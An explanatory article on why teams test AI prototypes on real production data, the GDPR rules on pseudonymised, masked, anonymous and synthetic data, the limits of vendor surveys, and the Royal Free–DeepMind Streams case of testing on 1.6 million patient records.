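# Why AI prototypes end up on production data and what synthetic data can realistically replace

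## Production data, test copies and what can stand in for them

Production data is the records a live service runs on, such as a phone company's accounts and invoices, a hospital's patient files or a bank's transactions. A prototype is an AI system that a team is trying out before anyone has approved it for regular use. Teams often try out prototypes on production data, or on copies of it, because they want to know how the system will behave with their own customers or patients, and they already have access to those people's records. Instead of using the real records as they are, a team can remove or replace the names in them, or reduce the records to statistics. It can also use synthetic data, which consists of artificial records that a programmer writes from rules or that a program produces after fitting a model to real ones.

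Take an invented telecom company with 200,000 customers. Its managers want a model that predicts which customers are about to cancel (the industry calls this churn) and an assistant that answers questions about bills. The customer table has one row per account, and three of the rows look like this:

| No. | Name | Born | Postcode | Plan | Monthly bill | Months as customer | Support calls, last 90 days | Cancelled |
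|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104417 | Marta Lindqvist | 14 Mar 1961 | 4021 | Fibre 500 | €49.90 | 87 | 3 | yes |
| 118302 | Tomás Ferreira | 2 Nov 1994 | 1150 | Mobile 20 GB | €18.00 | 5 | 4 | no |
| 163950 | Ingrid Vos | 29 Jul 1938 | 9163 | Landline + TV | €61.50 | 312 | 2 | no |

The company also keeps the messages that customers send to its support desk. Tomás Ferreira wrote this one in November:

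> Hello, Tomás Ferreira here, customer 118302. My October bill is €36 instead of €18. I was in hospital until the 12th so I only saw it today. My sister Inês paid it from her account, please refund her and not me. My number is 555 0142.

The table has no column for health and none for relatives. The message contains both.

### From first idea to release

Exploration comes first, when the team finds out whether the idea could work. An analyst checks an extract of the customer table to see whether the people who left had phoned support more often or had just lost a discount. A colleague pastes twenty support messages into a general-purpose language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) and reads the answers. The team mostly needs to learn the shape of the data: which columns exist, how many cells are empty and how customers phrase a complaint. France's data protection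 regulator, the CNIL, recommends a small-scale trial to check design choices. According to its *AI system development* (2026), developers may use fictitious, synthetic or anonymised data for this trial.

Building takes far more rows. To train the churn model, the team needs past customer records and what each customer did next. For Marta Lindqvist, that means everything the company knew about her on 31 August, plus the fact that she cancelled in September. If 1% of customers cancel in a given month, that is 2,000 out of 200,000, and a random sample of 1,000 rows would include about ten of them, too few to learn much from. So the team asks for the whole table, and for monthly versions of it covering a year or more, including people who have since left. The assistant, by contrast, is mostly a ready-made language model plus the company's tariffs and terms of service, which contain nothing about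 any person. Building it involves customer records if the team fine-tunes the model, which means continuing its training on, say, a few thousand old support messages and staff replies.

Then the team has to find out how well each prototype works. It tests the churn model on cases the model did not learn from. The team trains it on records up to June, uses it to predict who will leave in July, and compares the predictions with the customers who did leave. For the assistant, somebody collects a few hundred past questions, works out the correct answers and counts the assistant's mistakes. Working out the answers is harder than it sounds, because the answer to Tomás Ferreira's question is in his October invoice. A checker who has only his message can judge the tone of a reply and little else.

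In a pilot, the prototype is used with real customers. The assistant answers 2% of incoming billing questions while an employee reads along, and the churn model ranks current customers every Monday so that staff can phone the 500 most likely to leave. The prototype needs up-to-date records, since last month's extract will not show yesterday's payment. The CNIL divides the life of an AI system into a development phase (design, creating the dataset, training) and a deployment phase. A pilot fits neither phase well, because nobody has approved the system for regular use but customers are already getting its answers.

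### Production and everything around it

Software teams normally keep several versions of the same system. *Personal Data Breaches*, a guidance page from the Spanish regulator AEPD, describes the usual arrangement, in which programmers work in a development environment, test in a pre-production environment (many teams call it staging), and release to production, the version customers use. A non-production environment is any copy of a system that teams use for development, testing, analysis or model training and that doesn't serve users.

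AI work adds to the number of places that hold copies of production data. In *AI strategy blind spot*, Singh and Bidasaria list training pipelines and shared storage alongside test and staging systems. Drawing on their experience in database security and identity verification, they describe companies that treat these places as temporary and low-risk while the copies inside stay for years. The AEPD, which has seen the consequences as a regulator, writes that major breaches frequently begin in secondary systems, including forgotten test environments left open to the internet.

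### How real records get in

Somebody copies the database, or connects the prototype to the live one, or pastes or uploads records into a model or an outside service.

To copy a production database, an engineer exports the customer table or restores last night's backup onto a test server, where the data scientists work. Nothing they do there can break the live service. But the copy has its own passwords and access list, and it doesn't receive later updates. If a customer asks the company to erase her records, an employee deletes her from the live system, but her row stays on the test server until someone remembers to delete it.

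With a live connection, the team doesn't copy the data. It gives the prototype a login to the production database, or to an interface in front of it, and the prototype fetches Tomás Ferreira's invoice when he asks. The risk depends on what that login permits. A fault exposes little if the login can only read one customer's account at a time, but if it can also write, a faulty prototype can change or delete the company's billing records.

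Pasting and uploading require no engineering, so they are hard for the IT department to see. A support manager curious about the assistant pastes Tomás Ferreira's message into a chatbot in the browser. An analyst uploads a spreadsheet of 200,000 rows to a hosted service that trains models. In both cases, the records are now on another company's computers, under that company's terms for keeping and reusing them. The routes can also combine. An assistant that reads the billing database live but runs on a model hosted by an outside provider sends that provider part of a customer's account data with every answer.

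### One customer in several forms

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), is the EU's main data protection law. It applies to personal data, which the law defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", as quoted in the CNIL's *GDPR Developer Guide*. Every cell in the three rows above meets this definition, including the mundane ones. So does the churn model's output if it gives Tomás Ferreira a 70% chance of cancelling, because the figure describes him and staff will act on it.

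Removing the name does not change much. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, put its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* out for consultation in July 2026. Under the draft, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that someone could treat them differently, and a combination of ordinary attributes is enough. The board's example is a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. Ingrid Vos stands out in the telecom table in the same way, because very few people born in July 1938 live in postcode 9163 and have had the same phone company for 26 years.

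Here is her row again, as it might look after different treatments:

| Version | No. | Name | Born | Postcode | Plan | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 163950 | Ingrid Vos | 29 Jul 1938 | 9163 | Landline + TV | €61.50 |
| Pseudonymised | K7Q2 | (removed) | 29 Jul 1938 | 9163 | Landline + TV | €61.50 |
| Masked | 900871 | Anna Berg | 1 Jan 1938 | 91xx | Landline + TV | €61.50 |
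| Synthetic, from rules | 1 | Test Customer | 1 Jan 1970 | 0000 | Landline + TV | €60.00 |
| Synthetic, from a generator | 58 | (none) | 1941 | 9160 | Landline + TV | €58.20 |

Pseudonymised data has codes in place of direct identifiers, and someone can still link the codes back to people. Here the company keeps a separate list on which K7Q2 stands for Ingrid Vos. The CNIL's guide states that pseudonymised data remains personal data. It may be anonymous, however, for an organisation that receives the coded rows without the list. Following a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, the EDPB accepts that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. When a hospital sends coded excerpts of patient records to an independent research institute, for instance, their status for the institute depends on whether it could identify anyone by means it is reasonably likely to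 use.

Masking is an engineering term that the GDPR does not define. It means replacing or altering identifying values in real records, for example by using a false name, blurring a birth date or shortening a postcode. A record masked as "Anna Berg" still describes one real customer's plan and bill. Whether masked rows count as personal data depends on whether somebody could work back to that customer, which cannot always be determined from the masked table alone. Free text is harder to mask. A tool can blank out Tomás Ferreira's name, number and phone in his message but leave in that he was in hospital until the 12th and has a sister called Inês.

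The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, meaning data from which nobody can identify a person by means reasonably likely to be used. The risk of identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice. The EDPB's draft sets three tests: no combination of values may belong to just one individual, nobody should be able to link the data to other records about the same individual, and nobody should be able to infer from it something specific about a person that general knowledge would not supply. Data that passes all three is safely anonymous, and anything else needs a closer look. "Two thousand customers cancelled in September, after an average of 2.1 support calls" would pass. Statistics about small groups can still reveal information about one person, as in the board's salary example. A company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total, and an internal report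 shows that there are six of them, five of whom are in one team and earn €480,000 together. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

The two synthetic rows have different sources. A programmer wrote the rules behind "Test Customer" without using real records. The last row came from a generator, a program that learned the patterns in the real table and then produced new rows resembling them, so it does draw on real customers' data. The EDPB lists synthetic data, along with AI models, among the things from which someone might still extract information about a particular person, so synthetic records are not necessarily anonymous. Some generators limit this risk with differential privacy, a mathematical cap on how much any one person's record can change the result.

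### The GDPR rules that follow the data into testing

The AEPD writes that testing software with personal data counts as processing it, and that the usual obligations apply in development and pre-production as they do in production.

A company first needs a legal basis for using personal data. The law recognises six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and the legitimate interests of the organisation or a third party. Private companies that develop AI mostly rely on legitimate interests. For this basis, the CNIL requires that the interest be lawful and specific, that the harm to people's privacy not be disproportionate, and that the processing be necessary. Necessity matters most for a prototype. The company has to show that it could not have reached the same goal by less intrusive means, such as using anonymised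 data or data that doesn't relate to anyone. The churn team would not meet this condition if it could learn what it needs from artificial rows.

Purpose limitation means that an organisation collects data for a stated purpose and does not use it for an incompatible one. The European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* gives the example of a bank that holds a client's data for an account and a loan. The bank may use the data to check whether the client qualifies for a better loan, but it may not pass the data to insurers on the basis of the same contract. The telecom company collected Ingrid Vos's details to bill her. Before training a churn model on them, it has to weigh how close the new purpose is to the old one, the context in which it got the data, how sensitive the data is, how the reuse could affect her, and what safeguards it has. It can skip this test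 if it told customers about the reuse from the start or if they have consented.

Data minimisation requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose needs. A churn model doesn't need names or phone numbers, but it may well need 200,000 rows. The CNIL says expressly that minimisation does not forbid training on very large datasets, provided the developers decide beforehand which data is useful and collect only that. Storage limitation requires the organisation to keep personal data for as short a period as it can and to set dates for erasing or reviewing it, which is awkward for a team that wants records of customers who left two years ago.

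Security has to match the risk, and the AEPD points out that the risk can be higher in a test environment than in production. Outside contractors often work there, a different cloud provider may hold the data, and the code is less reliable. Health data, such as the record of Tomás Ferreira's hospital stay, belongs to the special categories, which an organisation may use only under a specific exemption. The best known is explicit consent.

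Who carries these duties depends on who is the controller and who is the processor. The controller decides why and how to use the personal data, and the processor handles it on the controller's instructions. The telecom company is the controller of its customer table. If it uploads the table to a hosted AI service that trains a churn model exactly as instructed, that service is a processor, and the two need a contract that says so. But according to the CNIL, a supplier that receives only a goal from its customer and designs the system itself is also a controller, with the full set of obligations.

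Removing names before uploading does not exempt the company from data protection rules. The EDPB gives the example of a retailer that sends excerpts from its customer records to an agency for analysis. Because the agency works on the retailer's behalf, the board assesses the data from the retailer's position. The retailer can identify the customers, so the excerpts are personal data for both companies.

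Part of this may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that included a narrower definition of personal data. The member states settled their own position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they would keep the present definition, add a provision on pseudonymisation and clarify the legal ground for using personal data in AI training. The campaign group noyb objects strongly to that last part, arguing in *AI* (2026) that the text would presume a legitimate interest for almost any use connected with AI. The European Parliament had not agreed its position by late October, and the GDPR stands as it is until the institutions reach a deal.

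## How common the practice is and the reasons teams give

Many companies develop and test on real personal data, but there is no reliable count of them. The most detailed figures come from Perforce, which sells data masking and synthetic data tools and so gains customers when managers worry about the practice.

### What the Perforce surveys measure

Perforce's *The 2025 State of Data Compliance and Security Report* (2025) is based on a survey of 280 people in leadership positions at organisations that handle sensitive consumer data, such as health or payment details. Almost half worked in IT operations or information security, and about a quarter in compliance or privacy. One in ten worked in software engineering, testing, data engineering or DevOps (the work of releasing and running software), so the figures mostly show what managers believe other people in the company do.

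Of these managers, 95% said their organisation works with sensitive data in software testing "sometimes", "often" or "very often". The equivalent figures were 90% for AI and 78% for software development. The rest answered "rarely" rather than "never". But the question did not separate prototypes from AI systems already in regular use, or raw records from masked ones, and 95% of the same respondents use static masking, which permanently masks a copy of the data before anyone works on it.

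Perforce surveyed more than 500 enterprise leaders for the next edition, *The Third Annual State of Data Compliance and Security Report* (2026). Its companion data sheet, *2026 State of AI and Data Privacy Report* (2026), gives the number as 518 and adds the figure for synthetic data.

| Share of respondents | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Breach or theft of sensitive data outside production | 60% | 34% |
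| Have a masking policy | 95% | 99% |
| Allow exceptions to data rules outside production | 84% | 84% |
| Allow them if the business accepts the risk | 10% | 29% |
| Use or have used synthetic data | 63% | 77% |
| Obstacle to protecting all data: quality suffers | 54% | 24% |
| Obstacle: slows innovation | 61% | 14% |
| Obstacle: too much effort | 20% | 23% |
| Obstacle: cost | 8% | 18% |
| Obstacle: users of the data want a full production copy | 8% | 10% |

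Several of these numbers are less reliable than they look. The breach question covered any breach or theft the organisation had experienced, with no time limit, although Perforce's introduction attributes the 60% to the past year. A company that had ever suffered a breach by 2025 would still count in 2026, so the fall from 60% to 34% must mean that the two groups of respondents differed or understood the question differently.

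The answer options inflate the 84%. Perforce counted respondents who ticked "We use data minimization" as allowing exceptions, and they were the largest group in both years (47% and 48%). But GDPR requires minimisation. If the telecom company deletes names and phone numbers before giving its analysts the customer table, it is following the rule, yet Perforce would count it as making an exception. The answer closest to an actual waiver is that the business accepts the risk.

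In 2025 the question about obstacles first stated that organisations ideally want to "irreversibly protect" all sensitive data outside production, then asked what was preventing this. Perforce also advertises its own masking as irreversible. A manager who thinks some tests legitimately need real values had to call that need an obstacle or answer that there were none. The share who blamed slower innovation then fell by 47 points in a year, which is hard to believe as a real change in how people work. The shares citing effort and the wish for a full copy barely changed, and worry about data quality ranked first or second in both years.

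The term "synthetic data" needs the same caution because, as Perforce notes, people use it for small scripts that write test rows, chatbot output, and masking under another name. In the 2025 survey, only 7% of respondents called synthetic data their usual choice for training AI models. Another 36% had tried it on a small scale, and 25% had run into trouble with speed, scale or realism. Meanwhile, 91% said companies should be allowed to use sensitive data in AI training and testing. Even allowing for the question's wording, many managers see nothing wrong with the practice in principle.

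### Speed and easy access

Independent researchers have mostly interviewed small groups of people who build systems. Their studies can't show what share of companies use real records, but they explain the reasons better than the Perforce surveys do.

Singh and Bidasaria give the simplest reason, which is that a copy of production is the fastest option and usually the easiest. An engineer can restore last night's backup with one command and get every table, including ones the team didn't request. To get a masked copy, someone has to find the columns that hold personal data, decide how to replace each one, run the replacement and check the result. According to Perforce, most organisations wait more than a day for fresh test data, and often weeks.

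Estonia gives an idea of how long teams wait when they can't copy production data. Its public agencies, banks and other companies exchange data through a common framework called X-Road. In *The challenge of generating and evolving real-life like synthetic test data* (2026), Tammisto, Shah and colleagues describe how teams test ordinary software, not AI, that depends on this exchange. No ready-made test data exists, but teams can order some from an agency by e-mail. The agency's staff create it mostly by hand, which is slow, expensive and prone to error. An AI team that needs records from several departments faces the same kind of wait, which it can avoid by copying the nightly backup.

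Using real records is sometimes slower than generating synthetic ones. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 people in the United States who build generative AI and 10 specialists in responsible AI. One practitioner had to delete real customers' feedback after 30 days and answer requests from those customers, but had neither obligation for a synthetic version. Another generated data to avoid the lengthy process of securing rights to real data. Teams seem to choose whichever option requires permission from fewer people. However, an interviewee in *Are Data Experts Buying into Differentially Private Synthetic Data?* (2024) pointed out that a team using synthetic data would still have to take its generator through privacy review and argue that the protection was sufficient.

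Company defaults also matter. *Lessons Learned* (2022), a study of privacy technology in industry, describes one company whose data stewards gave experimenters only a subset or a mock dataset, depending on the purpose. At another, analysts could open detailed client profiles with names, incomes and mortgages, because clients had consented to the main use of the data. Analysts there can end up prototyping on real records without a deliberate decision, since they already have access through their logins. A start-up engineer interviewed for *Are Data Experts Buying into Differentially Private Synthetic Data?* said that one trusted colleague handled most of the company's privacy questions. Some tools have also lacked a separate environment, as SaaStr learned when it used Replit's AI coding agent on a live database.

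### Messy formats and linked tables

Real tables contain problems that programmers don't think of when they invent test data, such as a postcode with a space in the middle, a birth date of 00/00/0000 from an older billing system, or a surname typed into the street field. Software professionals interviewed for *What Makes Agile Test Artifacts Useful?* (2020) complained that testers fill in random values, which miss boundary cases (values at the edge of what a system accepts) that occur in production. One wanted a method that would learn from production data how to generate suitable test data. A respondent to *A Survey on What Developers Think About Testing* (2023) also named the shortage of production-like test data as a problem. Both studies are about ordinary software, but a model that reads the same tables has to process the same errors.

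Machine-learning engineers also run into bugs that test data can miss. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 18 of them, and the bugs it records include special characters lost on the way to a model. If a program drops the accent from "Tomás", it may fail to match Tomás Ferreira's message to his account, and a test table of unaccented names would not show the bug.

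Links between tables are harder still to imitate. Customer number 118302 appears in the customer table, on every invoice, and in payment records and support messages. If a masking tool changes the number in one table but not the others, the billing assistant can no longer match the invoices to the customer. In the 2026 survey, 25% of respondents told Perforce that protecting data for AI and analytics breaks the relationships between records, and 32% had difficulty with unstructured sources, which would include support messages.

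The problem is worse when several organisations are involved. Estonian agencies do not synchronise their test systems, so a test person in one register may have no match in another, and some of the test data describes impossible situations. Test data also becomes outdated. Some family benefits are only for parents of newborns, for example, and after two years an unchanged test set has no newborns left. Tammisto and colleagues searched 1,013 publications for ways to create realistic test data and keep it up to date without touching the real records. Most methods needed real data to start from. Nine came close, but none met all the requirements. So if a team wants convincing fake records with working links, at least whoever builds the generator will often need access to the real records first.

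### Rare cases and the size of the copy

Suppose an unusual kind of invoice, with two plan changes and a refund in the same month, makes up a fraction p of all invoices. The chance that one randomly chosen invoice is not of this kind is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see the case at least once with 95% probability, the team needs that chance of missing to be no more than 5%:

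(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is almost −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A case that occurs once in 1,000 invoices takes about 3,000 invoices to find. One that occurs once in 100,000 takes about 300,000, and a sample of 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing it.

The telecom company has only 200,000 customers. If the rare case is a type of customer that occurs at a rate of 1 in 100,000, such as an account under legal guardianship that is also billed to a foreign address, the entire table would hold two examples on average, with a 14% chance of holding none. Rare invoices are easier to find because the company produces 2.4 million invoices a year.

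The number rises again because a system has to cope with many oddities. If there are 50, each occurring once in 10,000 records, a sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance of containing any particular one, but on average it will lack two or three of them. To have a 95% chance of seeing all 50, the team needs about 69,000 records. One example is enough to show that the assistant can get a case wrong, but not how often it does. To collect 30 examples of a type of invoice that occurs once in 100,000, the team would need about 3 million invoices.

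Most teams don't know p or what the oddities are, so they can't search for them. They copy all the data because a large random sample would already contain most of the personal data, and a full copy takes little extra work.

A targeted extract is enough once somebody can describe the case. An employee with access to the billing database might search a year's records for invoices with two plan changes and a refund, find about 24, and pass them on with the names removed. A programmer who has read the description may be able to write such an invoice by hand instead. To show the team which formats its program must handle, the employee can have the database count the patterns in each column and pass on the counts without the values. The list might show 199,640 entries with five digits and 317 with two digits, a space and three digits.

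An extract chosen this way overrepresents difficult cases, so it does not give the overall error rate. To estimate that, the team needs a random sample, though a much smaller one than people tend to assume. With about 1,000 randomly chosen billing questions and their correct answers, the team can estimate the assistant's accuracy to within roughly three percentage points, whether the company has 200,000 customers or 20 million. The churn model still needs most of the table, because so few customers cancel each month.

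*Towards Constraint Logic Programming over Strings for Test Data Generation* (2019) notes that testers often use production data because it is easy to gather, but that it never contains dates in the future. Even a full copy of a telecom company's production data, for example, has no invoices for a tariff that starts in January. If the company tests only on old records, it won't find mistakes in how it bills that tariff until January.

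### Demonstrations and failures after release

A manager who has to approve the billing assistant will want to see it answer a question about an account she knows. She can check its explanation of Tomás Ferreira's double bill against the invoice and what the support desk remembers. An answer about "Test Customer" only shows her that the software runs. Neither edition of the Perforce survey listed demonstrations as a possible reason, so there is no figure for how often teams use production data for them, but the interviews show the time pressure behind them. One practitioner told Kapania and colleagues that people were skipping checks on synthetic data because everything was urgent. Others doubted that synthetic data could match the distribution of real data. A team with a week left and no time to check its synthetic records has a fair reason to distrust them, and it already has the real ones.

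Developers also know that systems pass tests and then fail. In 2026, the technology news outlet VentureBeat ran several surveys on features built on language models, including AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Its July report, *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), reported that half of 157 enterprises had released an agent that passed internal evaluation and then failed. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) put the August figure at 61% of enterprises that test before release, counting only failures that reached customers in the previous 12 months. The August survey had 140 respondents, all readers or panel members who chose to take part.

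The October figure was much lower. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) reports that 42% of respondents who test before release had seen failures slip through, and that about half of those failures had reached customers. This implies that very roughly a fifth had seen failures reach customers, compared with 61% two months earlier. If both surveys looked back over a year, they overlapped by ten months, so most of the difference must come from who answered or how VentureBeat worded the question. Such failures are clearly common, but the percentage is unreliable.

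The failures push teams towards real users as well as real records. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) conducted 20 case studies of AI agents and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in a pilot or in production. They found that 75% of teams don't use formal benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers), partly because few suitable ones exist and building one is hard. These teams rely on expert feedback or on A/B tests, which compare results from different versions given to different groups of users. An expert reviewing the billing assistant would need customers' invoices, and an A/B test on customers would use their live accounts. Safety can also be a reason to use real records. For example, the developers of Streams, a hospital app, tested it on 1.6 million patient records.

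Teams that start on artificial data may only postpone the problem. In *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 European practitioners about turning machine-learning prototypes into working services. One trade-off they list is that a separate development environment speeds up development but makes the system harder to move to production. Another is that privacy limits on monitoring leave engineers seeing less of the live data, so they are slower to notice wrong predictions. The study also lists creating mock data among the changes practitioners make on the way to production, which suggests that at least some prototypes had not used it before.

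The VentureBeat figures don't record what data the failed tests used, so they don't show that more real data in testing would have prevented the failures. Old support messages were written to human staff, and customers may ask an assistant different questions that don't appear in those messages.

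## Streams: a hospital app tested on 1.6 million patient records

In autumn 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which ran three hospitals in north London, gave about 1.6 million identifiable patient records to DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. The two were testing Streams, their app that warned clinicians when a patient might have acute kidney injury (AKI), a sudden loss of kidney function. The trust gave safety as its reason for testing on real patients' records. Regulators, lawyers and judges argued over the decision to share the records until the end of 2024.

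Streams was ordinary software that applied the NHS Decision Tree, a fixed set of rules that England's public health service had told all its hospitals to use. The rules compare a patient's latest level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, with earlier results. If the change was large enough, the app sent an alert and the patient's history to a clinician's phone. In November 2015, DeepMind got ethics approval for a study that would have used machine learning to predict acute kidney injury, but by its own account it dropped that project and used the records only for Streams. The dispute was therefore about using patient records for testing, and nobody trained a model on them.

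### What the trust handed over

The High Court judgment in a later lawsuit, *Andrew Prismall v Google UK Limited & Anor* (Williams, 2023), describes how DeepMind received the records. The trust already had a data feed to University College London for an earlier AKI project. In October 2015 it switched the feed to DeepMind, because that was more efficient than closing it and setting up a new one. At the same time it sent up to four years of past records. According to Inside Privacy's summary of the regulator's findings, DeepMind began processing the records for safety testing on 18 November.

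The feed carried a message whenever a hospital admitted or discharged someone, ordered a test or received a result. A message could include the patient's name, address, date of birth and ethnic origin, and sometimes a clinician's notes. The main hospital in Hampstead supplied up to four years of past blood results, while Chase Farm Hospital supplied only one year. Clifford Chance's *Is this the end of the road for data privacy class actions* (2023) notes that for some people the data held only a name and part of an address. The data also covered people whose family doctor had merely sent a blood sample to the trust's laboratory.

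Nobody asked the patients, told them or gave them a way to opt out.

### The trust's case for live data

In mid-2016 Dame Fiona Caldicott, who advised the health service on patient confidentiality as National Data Guardian, asked the trust for an explanation. Its medical director, Stephen Powis, replied on 1 July in the Royal Free Hospital's *Request for information* (2016). He wrote that testing on live data before a hospital authorises a new IT system was "both normal practice and a clinical safety requirement", and cited ISB0160, an NHS safety standard. The concern is reasonable, because if an app files a blood result under the wrong patient, a doctor may treat the wrong person, and the hospital should find the fault before anyone relies on the app.

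Powis also had to explain why DeepMind needed so much history. The NHS rules use one year of creatinine results, but clinicians look further back, for instance to see whether a patient has had four kidney injuries in three years or once had a transplant. He argued that without the full history, a patient could come to avoidable harm once Streams was in full use. DeepMind later added that a hospital cannot predict who will be admitted, so the app must hold everyone's records.

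The tests were small. By the time of the letter, the trust had run three, on 14–16 December 2015, 6–12 February 2016 and 9–11 May 2016, thirteen days in total. Staff checked the wireless connection, whether the app was usable on the wards, and whether it showed the same information as the hospital's existing systems. More tests followed until December 2016. Cían Hughes, a doctor who had played a central part in developing Streams, estimated for the court that the tests over the whole year involved the data of 200 to 300 patients, fewer than one in 5,000 of the people whose records DeepMind held. Hughes was a Google employee and made the estimate about six years later in Google's defence, but nobody has produced a better one.

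In July, Powis wrote that the tests focused on refining the app's design and functionality. But in December, after the Guardian objected, Powis (2016) wrote that the trust had used patient information only to test the app in a live environment, never to develop it, and apologised if this had been unclear. Hughes gave the December account in court.

### Testing or direct care

The trust relied on implied consent for direct care as its legal basis. A hospital does not ask permission each time a ward sends a patient's details to the laboratory, because patients expect it and it is part of treating them. Caldicott did not think this covered Streams. In October 2016 she wrote to the Information Commissioner, who heads the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), that no clinician had yet used the app to provide care. That letter, the National Data Guardian's *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing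 of data with Google DeepMind* (2016), proposed suggesting to the trust that it consider taking the data back and suspend further updates. By December she had settled on a general rule that developing new technology is not direct care, even if the finished product will provide it. She sent this rule to Powis in the National Data Guardian's *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016).

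Powis's correction about development did not change her mind. ITPro's *Data guardian criticises DeepMind data sharing with NHS* reports that she wrote in February 2017 that the purpose of the transfer was to test Streams. In the same letter, she accepted that hospitals must test new systems carefully, but objected to the claim that patients had implicitly agreed to this use of their records.

The ICO announced its findings on 3 July 2017 (*Royal Free*, 2017). It found that the trust had not shown a valid legal basis for the testing under the Data Protection Act 1998, which preceded the GDPR but had similar principles. The trust had not told patients enough, and someone who had visited its emergency department in the previous five years would not have expected a company to have their record for testing an app. The trust also had not shown that DeepMind needed 1.6 million records, and so breached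 the forerunner of today's data minimisation rule. The contract did too little to limit what DeepMind processed. As the ICO's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case* points out, the trust carried out a privacy impact assessment, a study of the risks to patients, only after DeepMind had the data.

The ICO could have fined the trust up to £500,000, but instead asked it to sign an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials, explain how it would respect confidentiality in them, complete a privacy impact assessment and commission an independent audit. Some lawyers thought this far too mild. SCL's *Royal Free and the Road to Hell* (2017) contrasted it with the £100,000 penalty that Gloucester City Council was struggling to pay for a "serious oversight".

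The ICO directed its findings at the trust because it treated the trust as the controller and DeepMind as the processor. Powles and Hodson (2018) disputed this in *Response to DeepMind*, saying that DeepMind was arguably a joint controller. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, the main failings would have been the same if the hospital had tested the app without any outside company. DeepMind admitted that it had concentrated on what nurses and doctors wanted and neglected patients and the public. "We got that wrong," wrote Suleyman and King (2017) in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*.

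### The audit and the lawsuit

The trust hired the law firm Linklaters to do the audit and published it in 2018. Linklaters concluded that the trust's use of Streams was lawful. It treated testing as part of direct care because the only purpose of testing was eventually to treat patients. It also argued that a breach of confidence depends on whether the disclosure would trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional.

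Caldicott rejected both points. She replied that the patient's reasonable expectations should decide the matter, and that Linklaters leaned heavily on a case about anonymised information from before the Human Rights Act came into force (National Data Guardian, 2018). She also still doubted that it was proportionate to use so many people's records for a system that would benefit relatively few of them. She acknowledged that only the courts can rule on the common law of confidence, so neither opinion settled the question. In July 2019 the ICO closed its case, with no outstanding concerns about how Streams was processing data by then, but it did not reverse its findings about the tests.

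Andrew Prismall, a former patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people, but the courts did not decide the question. He dropped a first claim under data protection law in January 2022, after the Supreme Court had ruled against a similar mass claim in another case, and started a second for misuse of private information. English law allows one person to represent others only if they all have "the same interest", so every member of the group needed a realistic claim. The court therefore had to consider the weakest possible claim, such as that of somebody whose record showed a brief and trivial hospital visit that they had already made public. Williams found that such a person would lose, and dismissed the whole action in May 2023.

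The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (Sharp, Davies and Dingemans, 2024). The court stressed that it was not deciding whether individual patients had valid claims, and both sides accepted that such claims might succeed if they were not out of time. So no court has ruled on whether the testing was lawful. A case about misdirected pension statements, *Michael Farley and 431 others (Respondents) v Paymaster (1836) Limited* (2026), may affect what people can recover after a similar incident today. It was awaiting judgment in the UK Supreme Court in October 2026, and concerns whether a GDPR infringement must reach a threshold of seriousness before its victims can claim damages.

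### Which checks needed real patients

According to Hughes's evidence, DeepMind and the trust tested Streams in phases and used invented patients for most of them, so the safety argument can be examined phase by phase.

| Check | Data the testers used | Could invented patients do it? |
|---|---|---|
| The app's functions work | Thousands of automatically generated patients | Yes |
| Alerts appear in the right circumstances once the app is connected to a live feed | Made-up records sent through the feed | Yes |
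| The hospital's own data causes no unforeseen problems | Real patients of the kidney team | No |
| The app and the clinicians identify the same cases | The same real patients | No |

Invented patients are better than real ones for testing the alert rules. If a rule calls for an alert when creatinine reaches one and a half times the patient's usual level, a tester can invent one patient just below that threshold, one exactly on it and one just above, and know in advance what the app should do for each. Thirteen days on a hospital ward may not produce any of these cases.

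Real records were useful because the hospital's data contained problems that nobody had thought to include in synthetic data. Clinicians compared their own diagnoses with the app's alerts, and the on-site work revealed faults in how the data reached Streams. DeepMind then wrote synthetic cases that reproduced the faults, fixed the faults and took the app through all three phases of testing again. Once the faults were known, its engineers did not need the original patients' records to work on them.

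If such a comparison found no mismatches in 300 patients, it would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, by the same arithmetic as for rare invoices. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 patients without a mismatch, each with a clinician's judgement to compare against. The kidney team's patients were also a narrow sample, because Streams was meant to help find cases that might otherwise go unnoticed, and some of those would be on other wards. So there is a fair argument that the trust should have tested on more people. But it did not run that larger test, and even 30,000 patients are under 2% of the records it handed over.

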